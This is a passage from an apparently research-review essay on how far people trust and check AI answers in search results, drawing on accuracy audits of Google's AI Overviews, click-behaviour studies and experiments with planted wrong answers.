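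Labels had a different effect in the medical study, where Shekar and colleagues told each of 100 people that all the answers they would read came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. Compared with the other two labels, the doctor label raised trust in the model's accurate answers but made no clear difference to trust in its inaccurate ones. Taken at face value, this means a false label helped people tell good answers from poor ones. Perhaps readers sensed something wrong with the poor answers, so the doctor label didn't make them trust those answers more. But only about 33 people saw each label, and each of them read only three or four answers of each kind, so the result needs a larger test before anyone relies on it. Joos and colleagues cite a larger experiment by Li and Yang in which putting an AI label on both real AI-generated misinformation and human-written content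 had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the content was.

Distrusting AI in general doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones either. Spearing and colleagues warned some participants, before they read the misleading economics article, that AI models can be biased and invent evidence. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it didn't reliably reduce the article's influence. A correction after the article, which described its evidence as largely incorrect and listed criticisms of the theory, did reduce it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that suspicious readers knew too little economics to find the flaws themselves.

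If suspicion only moves readers' threshold for accepting answers, its effect can be roughly estimated from the medical study's figures. Readers with the same discernment (d' of 0.52) who became wary enough to accept 85% of good answers instead of 95% would accept about 70% of poor answers instead of 87%.

| | Trusting readers | Suspicious readers |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 95% | 85% |
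| Poor answers accepted | 87% | 70% |
| Correct decisions per 100 answers, if 44 are poor | 59 | 61 |
| Correct decisions per 100 answers, if 10 are poor | 87 | 80 |

At GPT-3's error rate, suspicion helps readers a little. If only one answer in ten is poor, suspicious readers reject about five more good answers for each extra poor one they catch. Suspicion is then worthwhile only if accepting a poor answer does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

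## How often are AI answers in search results wrong, and how often do people check them?

Whether readers would benefit from being more suspicious depends on how often the answers they read are wrong. Several teams tested Google's AI Overviews in 2026. Their results seem to conflict because the teams counted different things, and much of what they counted isn't error. One team judged 9% of the answers wrong. Another, working on health questions, found that the cited pages failed to support more than 40% of the statements that carried a citation.

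### Grading an answer claim by claim

Xu and colleagues collected the searches trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and ran them through Google in an automated browser with no search history. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. That share is probably lower than in everyday use, because more than half of the searches were about sport, and only 9.8% of those brought up an Overview.

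The researchers then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into claims that stated one fact each. The model replaced pronouns with names so that every claim made sense on its own. A typical Overview yielded 12 claims. The model compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the Overview cited and gave the claim one of five grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of 98,020 claims |
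|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) | 2.7% |
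| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

The last three grades make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Two people regraded 100 of the claims, 20 from each grade, and disagreed with the model on only two, both of which it had graded too leniently. The splitting step was less reliable. It missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of Overviews, so those facts went ungraded.

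The unsupported share of 11.0% is probably too high for this sample. The researchers couldn't retrieve text from social media and video sites, which supplied about 14% of the citations. If those sites supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

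The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of Overviews and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%. Health Overviews had the highest share of supported claims, 94.8%, but the sample included only 74 of them.

### Why an unsupported claim may be true

Most of the unsupported claims (63%) fall under "omitted", which means only that no cited page mentions them. These claims can still be true, because the model that writes the Overviews also learned many facts in training. AXS, for example, may well have sold tickets for Coachella. Conversely, a claim that repeats an error from a cited page is graded "clear" even though it is false. The 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts are the most likely to be wrong, though the error may be on the page instead.

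Agnoli and colleagues directly compared the accuracy of health Overviews with how well their citations supported them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and what mistakes it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded each Overview against the physicians' list, and a separate classifier judged whether the cited pages supported each statement. The two scores were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. On this evidence, a health Overview is no more likely to be medically right when its citations support it. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mostly from its training, or look for matching citations afterwards, but they can't tell which from their data.

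In the same audit, physicians had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid for 2,065 health questions, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overviews did better on broader tests. Of the 861 graded for factual errors in general, 93.4% had none, and 94.9% of the 413 on possible emergencies sent people to care with the right urgency. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost.

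The 22.2% error rate doesn't apply to ordinary health searches, because it covers questions where physicians expected a particular mistake and because the audit's questions averaged 44 words, much longer than most people type. The physicians also wrote their lists with longer chatbot replies in mind, so short Overviews lost points for omissions.

### The New York Times test and Google's reply

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews, and published the results in April 2026. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reprints the article. Oumi put 4,326 questions to Google from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one agreed answer each. One question asked for the year in which Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Oumi used one model to check whether each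 answer was right and another to check whether the cited pages supported every claim in the Overview.

In October 2025, 85% of the Google AI Overviews tested were correct. In February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, 91% were correct. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi calculated that only 39% of Overviews in February were both correct and fully supported.

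A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", partly because SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. The spokesperson also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but only on small samples, one of which had 25 Overviews.

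Google's remaining criticism, that people don't search for the kinds of things SimpleQA asks about, is the most serious. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "somewhat valid" but added that outside tests are essential. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so they are unusually hard. The error rate for ordinary look-ups is therefore probably below 9%. It could be higher for questions that have no single short answer, which SimpleQA leaves out.

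This also weakens the most repeated figure from the article, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate multiplies the error rate on hard questions by all of Google's searches, many of which don't show an Overview.

Google has not responded with comparable figures. In its own tests, Gemini 3 working alone was wrong 28% of the time, and the company said Overviews do better because they draw on search results. According to Ortiz, computer scientist David Bader pointed out that Google has published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. The Decoder adds that nobody tested whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. Readers need both error rates to choose between an Overview and the links below it.

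| Who measured | When (2026) | Searches | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | February | Hard factual questions | 9% of answers wrong; 33% of claims unsupported |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April | Trending searches | 11.0% of claims unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September | Long health questions | About 43% of cited statements unsupported; 22.2% of answers made a mistake that physicians had named in advance |

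The three shares of unsupported claims differ partly because the standards differ. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere in any page that the Overview cited. Oumi looked only at the passages that the citations pointed to. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier that was stricter than human judges. They corrected for this, but the corrected estimate is uncertain, ranging from 31% to 55% unsupported. Their questions were also more complex, and the share of supported claims fell as complexity rose.

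### A fixed level of trust goes out of date

A reader who stayed 88% sure of every Overview would have been overconfident by three points on Oumi's questions in October and underconfident by three points in February. By the rule for when to check, checking was worthwhile in October only if a mistake would be at least about 7 times as bad as the trouble of checking, and in February only if it would be at least about 11 times as bad. The February figure is also out of date, because Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May.

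Readers have little chance of noticing these changes from their own searches, which are a small and noisy sample. Google may answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong seconds later. Someone who judged Overviews by whether the linked pages supported them would also have found more gaps in February than in October, and so would have trusted the answers less even though they had improved.

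A person who accepted only fully supported Overviews in February would have rejected 56% of the correct ones. This figure overstates the problem for someone who wants a single fact, because Oumi required support for every claim in the Overview, not just the one that answered the question. But the links may not confirm even a single date. For the Bob Marley question, one linked page didn't mention the opening, another was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both 1986 and 1987.

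An answer can also become outdated when the facts change. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) included a quiz question about which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname, but the researchers note that it had changed to Guyana by late November.

### How rarely people click

Readers who can't tell whether an AI answer is wrong can look it up, but they rarely click the sources it cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* uses browsing records that Pew Research Center collected in March 2025. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages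 without one.

The 1% is somewhat too low because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links. They also recorded the search pages in April, weeks after people had visited them, so some people may have seen a different Overview or none. People may click less on pages with an Overview because of what they were searching for. The differences in clicking remained after the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the search, but they couldn't control for why people were searching.

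Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks in January and February 2026, a browser extension recorded their searches and clicks. It left the search results unchanged for 396 randomly chosen people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. Afterwards, more than 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

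Google produced an Overview for about 42% of the searches in these two groups. On those searches, hiding it made a large difference.

| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
| Outside clicks per search, Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
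| Outside clicks per search, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

This is the 38% fall in clicks that Xu and colleagues cite. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, but Google doesn't place them at random, so searches that produce one lower down may be a different kind of search.

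Agarwal and Sen's extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. This group clicked even less and was less satisfied, but the comparison is weaker because many members dropped out or found ways around the extension.

Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, defended AI Overviews in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, writing that people were happier and were "searching more than ever". Agarwal and Sen found no sign of either effect. People who saw Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and people who didn't made about 93, a gap that chance could easily explain. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5.

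The claim about higher-quality clicks is harder to test. If Overviews prevented only pointless visits, the extra visits people made when Overviews were hidden should have been short. Agarwal and Sen examined this in a revised version of their paper. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, they found no measurable difference between the groups with and without Overviews in how often people left a site at once, how long they stayed, or how often they returned to the search page. They also raised their estimate of the fall in clicks slightly, to 39.8%, in the revision, which PPC Land dates to June 2026.

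Wang, Gleason and colleagues also concluded from an August 2026 experiment that AI in search sends fewer readers to publishers without improving the experience of searching (Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*). The loss may be smaller for some sites. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Wikipedia, an obvious place to check a fact, lost only about 5% of its visits from search because of Overviews, though Google disputes how the researchers measured this.

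### What a missing click means

Most of the lost clicks were probably not attempts to check an answer. On a page without an Overview, people click to get the answer, so the 38% mainly reflects people taking it from the box instead of a website. Some checking is lost too, because a person who opens two pages may notice that they disagree.

The 1% of visits that led to a cited source is closer to a measure of checking, but it is ambiguous too. The people who didn't click could include someone who half remembered a museum's opening date and found it confirmed, and a parent who believed advice about a head injury because it appeared on Google, though only the parent should have checked. They could also include someone who disbelieved the AI answer and phoned a nurse.

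The checking rule suggests that leaving most answers unchecked is reasonable. If a check takes half a minute and 9% of answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be worse for the reader than losing about five and a half minutes. Many searches don't meet that condition, but some clearly do, and we can't tell from a rate of 1% across all searches whether people checked the answers to those.

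None of these click studies checked the accuracy of the Overviews people saw or measured how much was at stake, so they can't show whether people click more when an Overview is wrong or when the stakes are high. Agarwal and Sen's satisfaction ratings don't show whether the Overviews were accurate, since people can be equally satisfied with right and wrong answers if they never find out which were wrong.

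### What people say about their trust

In a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, 50% of people said they trusted AI answers in search results, and about a third said they regularly clicked through to the sources. In a survey on health information that year by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63% of people called AI-generated answers reliable.

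Comparing these percentages with an accuracy of 91% doesn't show that people trust Overviews too little, because the percentages measure how many people trust them, not how confident each person is. If half the public were completely sure of every Overview and the other half rejected all of them, a survey would report 50% trust, but nobody's confidence would match the Overviews' accuracy. The marketing scholar Olivier Toubia described a more common mistake to Ortiz. He thinks people who know that Overviews are right about 90% of the time convince themselves that their own question is always among the 90%.

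People's reports of how often they click through to sources also don't match the browsing records well. Even if the third of people who say they do so regularly made all the source clicks that Pew recorded, and searched as much as everyone else, they would have clicked a source on only about 3% of their visits. The two studies covered different people, and "regularly" can mean many things, but people probably also overstate how often they check.

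The Reuters Institute found that people who trust AI answers click through to the sources more often. Agarwal and Sen's records seem to show the reverse. When Overviews were on the page, people who rated their trust in AI information at 4 or 5 out of 5 made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than people who trusted it less. The gap was only about 0.02 when the Overviews were hidden, although chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

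Both findings can be true because they concern different clicks. Someone who distrusts the AI answer may scroll past it and open an ordinary result, which counts as an outside click but not as a click on the answer's sources. Someone who trusts the answer reads it and sometimes follows one of its links to learn more. If so, clicks on the cited sources partly reflect interest in the answer, and researchers shouldn't treat them as a measure of doubt.

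At the start of 2026, Agarwal and Sen's participants rated their trust in AI-generated information at an average of 3.4 out of 5. Two weeks later, the average was 3.3 among those who had seen Overviews as usual and 3.2 among those who had seen none. Trust would have to respond to experience to follow the quality of the answers, but here a large change in experience hardly affected it, though two weeks is a short time.

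### Who decides to check

Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment on what makes people check an answer. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it, and made the chatbot wrong on three questions chosen at random. For example, one question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer was either bottlenose dolphins, which is right, or Asian elephants, which is wrong. Half the participants had a chatbot with a warm manner and the rest had a neutral one. Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on people's own reports.

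Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, especially how much they already trusted chatbots, and not on properties of the answer. Some checked every time, in some cases because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Others never saw a reason to check.

Checking does little for discernment when some people check every answer and others check none. Suppose ten people each read 100 answers, 9 of them wrong, and three of the ten check everything while the others check nothing. Together they check 300 answers, 30% of the total, and find 27 of the 90 errors. The other 273 checks confirm answers that were already right. Seven people catch no errors, even though an average checking rate of 30% would sound fairly responsible.

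People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more than with the neutral one's. People who knew more about chatbots did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong.

People can be more likely to check an answer when its wording expresses doubt. Ortiz describes an experiment by Sap's group in which participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. When those words expressed certainty, nearly 90% of people relied on them, and when they expressed uncertainty, about 90% chose to look up the answer. Readers may therefore be better at choosing which answers to check if a model expresses doubt where it is likely to be wrong, rather than sounding equally sure of everything. Yazan and colleagues varied whether their chatbot was right and how warm it sounded, but not how sure it claimed to be.

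The experiment had low stakes, at 10 pence a question, and people might check more carefully when their health is involved. Participants also knew they were reading a chatbot's answer. People who mistake an answer box for ordinary search results may rely instead on their trust in Google, which they have had much longer to develop.

Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The advantage of a second AI may be partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had planted the wrong answers and another chatbot was unlikely to repeat them. Outside the laboratory, different models often make the same mistakes, so a second one would catch fewer of them.

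## Do AI answers in search results change beliefs, and do people catch the errors?

Search engines put answers at the top of the page years before language models wrote them. Google's featured snippets each show a passage copied from one web page, and by estimates from around 2022 they appeared in 13% to 27% of searches. Since the text is copied, experiments with snippets show how much readers trust an answer because of its place on the results page.

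### Readers already trusted the top of the page

People without strong views on an election or a medical treatment tend to adopt whichever view dominates the ordinary search results ranked at the top, which researchers call the search engine manipulation effect. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) found that people are more likely to answer a question correctly when the results lean towards correct information, and less likely when they lean towards wrong information.

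A single featured snippet, a boxed answer on a search results page, can have a similar effect. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, gave 96 British adults four medical questions that most people in a pilot study couldn't answer, such as whether traction (stretching the spine) relieves low back pain. Participants answered each question before and after looking at a results page. For one question the page had no snippet, and for the others it had a correct snippet, an incorrect one, or one that contradicted the participant's first answer.

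The share of correct answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0% after participants saw a correct snippet and fell from 62.5% to 32.3% after they saw a wrong one. Their confidence afterwards was 4.89 out of 7 in both cases. If agreeing with a snippet counts as accepting it, the shares of correct answers are enough to calculate the two signal detection measures.

| | Before seeing the page | After |
|---|---|---|
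| Agreed with the right snippet's answer | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Agreed with the wrong snippet's answer | 37.5% | 67.7% |
| Discernment (d') | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | 0.03 | −0.57 |

With so few people, the drop in discernment could be due to chance, but the change in threshold is much too large to be. Participants became far more willing to accept whatever the box contained, and no better at telling whether it was right.

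Participants even rated the wrong snippets as more credible than the right ones (8.5 against 6.8 on an 11-point scale), but each question had only one right and one wrong passage, so the wording of a few passages could explain this. The published significance tests also seem to count each person's answer ten times, once for every search result they rated. When each answer is counted once, the fall after a wrong snippet is still far beyond chance, and the rise after a right one is fairly convincing (p is about 0.02).

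Participants couldn't open any of the pages, so they had no way to check. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) let people open the pages in a later experiment, reported in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*. They recruited 182 people without strong views on topics such as school uniforms, and balanced the top results for and against. Participants' attitudes still moved towards the snippet, and they tended to adopt its kind of argument, such as a moral or economic one.

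### One-sided summaries move opinions

A language model writes a new text, so it can also leave things out. Xu, Dash and colleagues tested the effect of such omissions in April 2025 with the mock search pages they showed to 2,004 Americans. Each page listed twelve results on a disputed health topic in random order. Four described benefits, four harms, and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those results with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. Readers without a summary could find the same information on the page, so any difference between the groups comes from emphasis.

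| Change compared with no summary (six-point scales) | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, such as whether raw milk is good or bad | +0.38 (0.25 standard deviations) | −0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention, such as drinking raw milk | +0.15 (0.09, could be chance) | −0.35 (0.21) |
| Views on related policies | +0.06 (0.04, could be chance) | −0.34 (0.23) |

These effects are small by the usual standards, but people read only one short text, once. A random reader from the group that read about benefits will have a more favourable attitude than a random reader from the other group about 64% of the time.

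Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle did, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms. For intentions and policy views, the effect of position was too small to distinguish from chance. Position probably matters less than whether there is a summary at all, but it still matters somewhat because searchers look most at the top left of the page, as Allawati and colleagues confirmed with eye tracking.

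The summaries had larger effects on people with more general trust in AI, though not on every measure. Each extra point of trust on a six-point scale added about 0.25 points to the effect of a benefit summary on attitudes. Benefit summaries had no clear effect on the attitudes of people who rated their trust below about 3.4. Harm summaries changed attitudes about equally at all levels of trust, but they changed intentions and policy views more among people who trusted AI more. Participants rated their trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced the rating.

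If trust in AI affects how much a summary persuades, then recognising that AI wrote it should matter too. The experiment allows a rough test because 387 people misjudged whether the page had contained an AI summary. When Xu, Dash and colleagues excluded them, the pattern of results was the same, but the effect on attitudes was slightly larger. A calculation from the effects with and without these people suggests that their attitudes shifted about two-thirds as much as everyone else's. That estimate is very imprecise, and people who overlook a label may also have read less of the summary.

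This experiment measured persuasion and can't show whether people accept errors. Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, so a summary of its harms makes readers better informed and a summary of its benefits makes them worse informed. For fluoride in tap water, the reverse is arguably true. The researchers pooled their four topics and found that summaries of benefits and of harms changed attitudes about equally. Which side a summary takes therefore seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. But pooling mixes more and less accurate summaries on each side, so we can't tell whether readers resisted the less accurate ones.

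### When the search itself leans one way

The wording of a search can tilt Google's AI answer, even though Google presumably doesn't instruct its model to argue for one side. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) describe running neutral and conspiratorial searches about two conspiracy theories for a week in January 2026. One is that the trails behind aircraft are secret attempts to modify the weather ("chemtrails"), and the other is that "15-minute cities", a planning idea about having shops and services close to home, are a plot to monitor and control residents.

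Searches worded in conspiratorial terms returned noticeably different AI Overviews, especially for lesser-known claims. Most of these Overviews rejected the conspiracy theory, but often did little more than call it "misinformation" and gave no argument. The worst results concerned 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described the suspicion of surveillance as a concern of "critics". Another Overview in the study cited a page selling a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist.

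Google replied that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate and that they aim to match web content to the words of a search. That matching is the problem, because someone who searches for "15 minute city segregation" probably suspects a plot already, and so is more likely than a neutral searcher to get an answer that takes the suspicion seriously. The ordinary results weren't reliably better, since the same searches also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. The researchers studied the content of the Overviews and did not measure what readers came to believe.

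### Choosing a car with a model that makes mistakes

Testing whether people catch errors requires questions with definite answers. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and choosing between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Each person made five such choices. One group used an ordinary search engine built on Bing, and the other used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences without links. The researchers told the second group that the tool was AI.

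The model was usually right about the first four pairs. For the last choice, the researchers picked a vehicle it often got wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model mixed up the cargo space figures for seats up and seats folded down.

| | Ordinary search | Model-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
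| Correct, last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the last choice, 27 of the 51 people using the model got a wrong answer from it. None of them caught the mistake or went back to query one of the measurements, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 (47%) got accurate answers, and all of them chose the right car.

The two groups searched differently. Most people who got a wrong answer with a single search had copied the researchers' question into the tool, whereas people who reworded it tended to get the right answer. All 11 people who made four or more searches, probably looking up each measurement separately, got accurate figures without knowing there was an error to avoid.

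Both groups rated their results about equally reliable, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5, although half of the model's users had relied on a false figure. Users' satisfaction didn't reflect the mistake either, as in the Google field experiment, where people were equally satisfied with and without AI Overviews.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make errors visible. They gave 120 people a model-based tool and three choices to make, the last again involving the 4Runner. A third of the participants saw plain-text answers. Another third saw each measurement highlighted in green if the model had given the number a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. The rest saw only the red highlights. This probability is how likely the model was to write that number, not how likely the number was to be true.

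Accuracy was high in every group on the first two choices. On the third, 26% of people who saw plain text were right, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

The highlights worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions when the model was more likely to be wrong. With plain text, 19 people asked the model to compare the two vehicles directly, and only 2 of them asked a useful follow-up question on either the second or the third choice. All 19 were right on the second choice and wrong on the third. With highlights, 5 of the 24 people who asked for a direct comparison (21%) followed up on the second choice, where the model was right, and 15 of 31 (48%) did so on the third, where it was often wrong.

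Catching the error was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search of the third choice, so asking again would normally fix the mistake. They had also chosen an error that the model produced with low confidence, and models can produce wrong numbers with high confidence. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

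### A wrong answer at the top of a search page

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a separate AI tool doesn't show other results beneath its answer, as a search page does. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to Google's current design. Its 261 participants each got one medical question and a working search page where they could type any search and open any result. One group saw only links. Another also saw a box at the top written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had told to answer the question wrongly.

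Of the participants who saw only links, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also saw an AI answer box with a wrong answer. A drop of this size would be expected if about a third of people copied the box's answer and the rest answered as they would have without it. Confidence was almost the same in the two groups (5.33 and 5.27 out of 7). The box also reduced the share of people who opened any result, from 85.2% to 64.2%.

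A third group saw the same box with the wrong answer, beside a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but refused to give answers. Many found this tiresome, and one participant asked the coach to just tell them the answer. The group spent about three minutes talking to it, and only 42.4% opened a result. In the end, 52.2% answered correctly, which was not clearly better than with the box alone or clearly worse than with links.

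Across all groups, 89.4% of participants correctly answered that melatonin helps with jet lag, but only 41.7% correctly answered that antioxidants don't help with female infertility, and 32.6% that traction doesn't help with back pain. If the groups were spread evenly over the questions, about 56 people had a box prepared for them with the wrong answer that melatonin doesn't work, and at most nine of them believed it. Wrong boxes seem to have misled people mainly when they presented an ineffective treatment as effective.

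The other search results on the page may explain this. They were about twice as likely to contain only a "yes" as only a "no", and 56% of first clicks went to yes-only results, against 1.8% to no-only results. A box claiming that melatonin is useless contradicted most of the results below it, and perhaps also what people had heard, while a box recommending traction was consistent with them. Readers may therefore catch some errors by noticing that an answer conflicts with the other results, but this doesn't help when those results lean the same way as the error.

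Every box in this experiment was wrong, so its results can't show whether people would have trusted a correct one more. They also can't show whether recognising the box as AI affects readers' trust, because the researchers didn't vary that. No published experiment appears to have put the same wrong answer in a search-results box with and without an AI label.

The closest substitute is a comparison with the snippet experiment from four years earlier, which used the same three questions and one more. Without a box, people were right about equally often in the two experiments (65.6% and 65.9%). When the box showed a wrong passage copied from a web page, 32.3% of people were right, compared with 43.2% when it showed a wrong answer written by a model. The model's answer did somewhat less harm, but the gap could be chance, and only people in the later experiment could open the results. There is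 no sign here that people rejected errors far more often when a model wrote them.

Other experiments have planted errors outside search, with similar results. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant, which the researchers silently replaced in the last round with one that gave wrong answers. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to about 20%, but confidence barely changed. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Compared with people who had no advice, those who had it were correct about a third as often and were nearly twice as confident. Hardly anyone with the advice said they didn't know.

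The last result held whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested, which is how most searchers see AI Overviews. Someone who would otherwise have said "I don't know" might have gone on to ask a doctor. Tests that allow only yes or no answers can't detect this effect.

### How much of this happens in everyday searching?

Experiments with planted errors show what people gain from right answers and lose from wrong ones, but everyday harm also depends on how often answers are wrong. In the February 2026 test for The New York Times, 9% of AI Overviews were wrong on hard factual questions, and the share is probably lower for ordinary ones.

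| Share of people who were correct | No box or model | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, medical snippets | 65.6% | 75.0% | 32.3% |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, choosing a car | 92% to 93% | 95.3% on the easier choices | None of the 27 who got one |
| Bink, Risius and colleagues, medical search | 65.9% | Not tested | 43.2% |

If snippets were wrong 9% of the time, readers in the first experiment would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 65.6% without a snippet. Snippets would lower accuracy only if they were wrong more than about 22% of the time, or about 42% after adjusting for the groups' different shares of correct answers at the start. So snippets can make people's beliefs more accurate on average even if people are very bad at spotting the errors.

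In the car experiment, people using ordinary search were wrong only about 7% of the time, which leaves much less room for an AI tool to improve accuracy. People who accept every answer are right as often as the tool is, so a tool with a higher error rate would make their choices faster but worse. Whether an answer box helps therefore depends on how well people would do without it. It helps more with obscure medical questions than with facts that a manufacturer's page states plainly.

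These estimates assume that people treat a wrong answer the same way whether errors are common or rare. People do react to errors they notice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants who had seen an AI tool make one error would pay an average of $0.27 to use it, compared with $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no clear difference. But searchers often never learn that an answer was wrong, and the people who chose the wrong car still rated the tool as reliable. When errors are rare and nobody points them out, people have little reason to become more careful, so everyday searchers may be even less alert than people in a laboratory.

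The researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and participants in the 2026 medical experiment rated their knowledge of the topics between 1.8 and 3.1 out of 7. In the 2022 experiment, 80.4% of people who had been unsure of their first answer ended up with a wrong answer after seeing a wrong snippet, compared with 43.8% of those who had been confident. Someone who looks up a half-remembered fact in everyday life is therefore better protected than the participants who were unsure. But people also search because they don't know something, and a parent with an injured child is more like those unsure participants.

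Motivation probably matters too. Participants in the 2026 medical experiment earned £1 for about seven minutes, and their answers had no consequences for them. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often. They still said it far less often than people without the AI. A real illness may motivate people more than a bonus, but it also makes them tired and frightened.

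Real errors can be harder to notice than planted ones because they often concern a detail. The Decoder describes an Overview that gave the Neuse River as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, instead of the Little River. Google had found the right tourism website but misread it. Another Overview found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated there was no record of his induction. Both answers look plausible to someone who doesn't already know the facts, and neither contradicts a common belief.

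People could easily have caught both errors, since the source that Google had found contained the right answer. But they would have had to open it, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* reports that people opened a cited source on only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. In the laboratory, 64.2% of people who saw the box with the wrong answer opened at least one result, probably because the researchers had given them a question to answer and nothing else to do.

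## What does research on disguised advertising show about disclosure?

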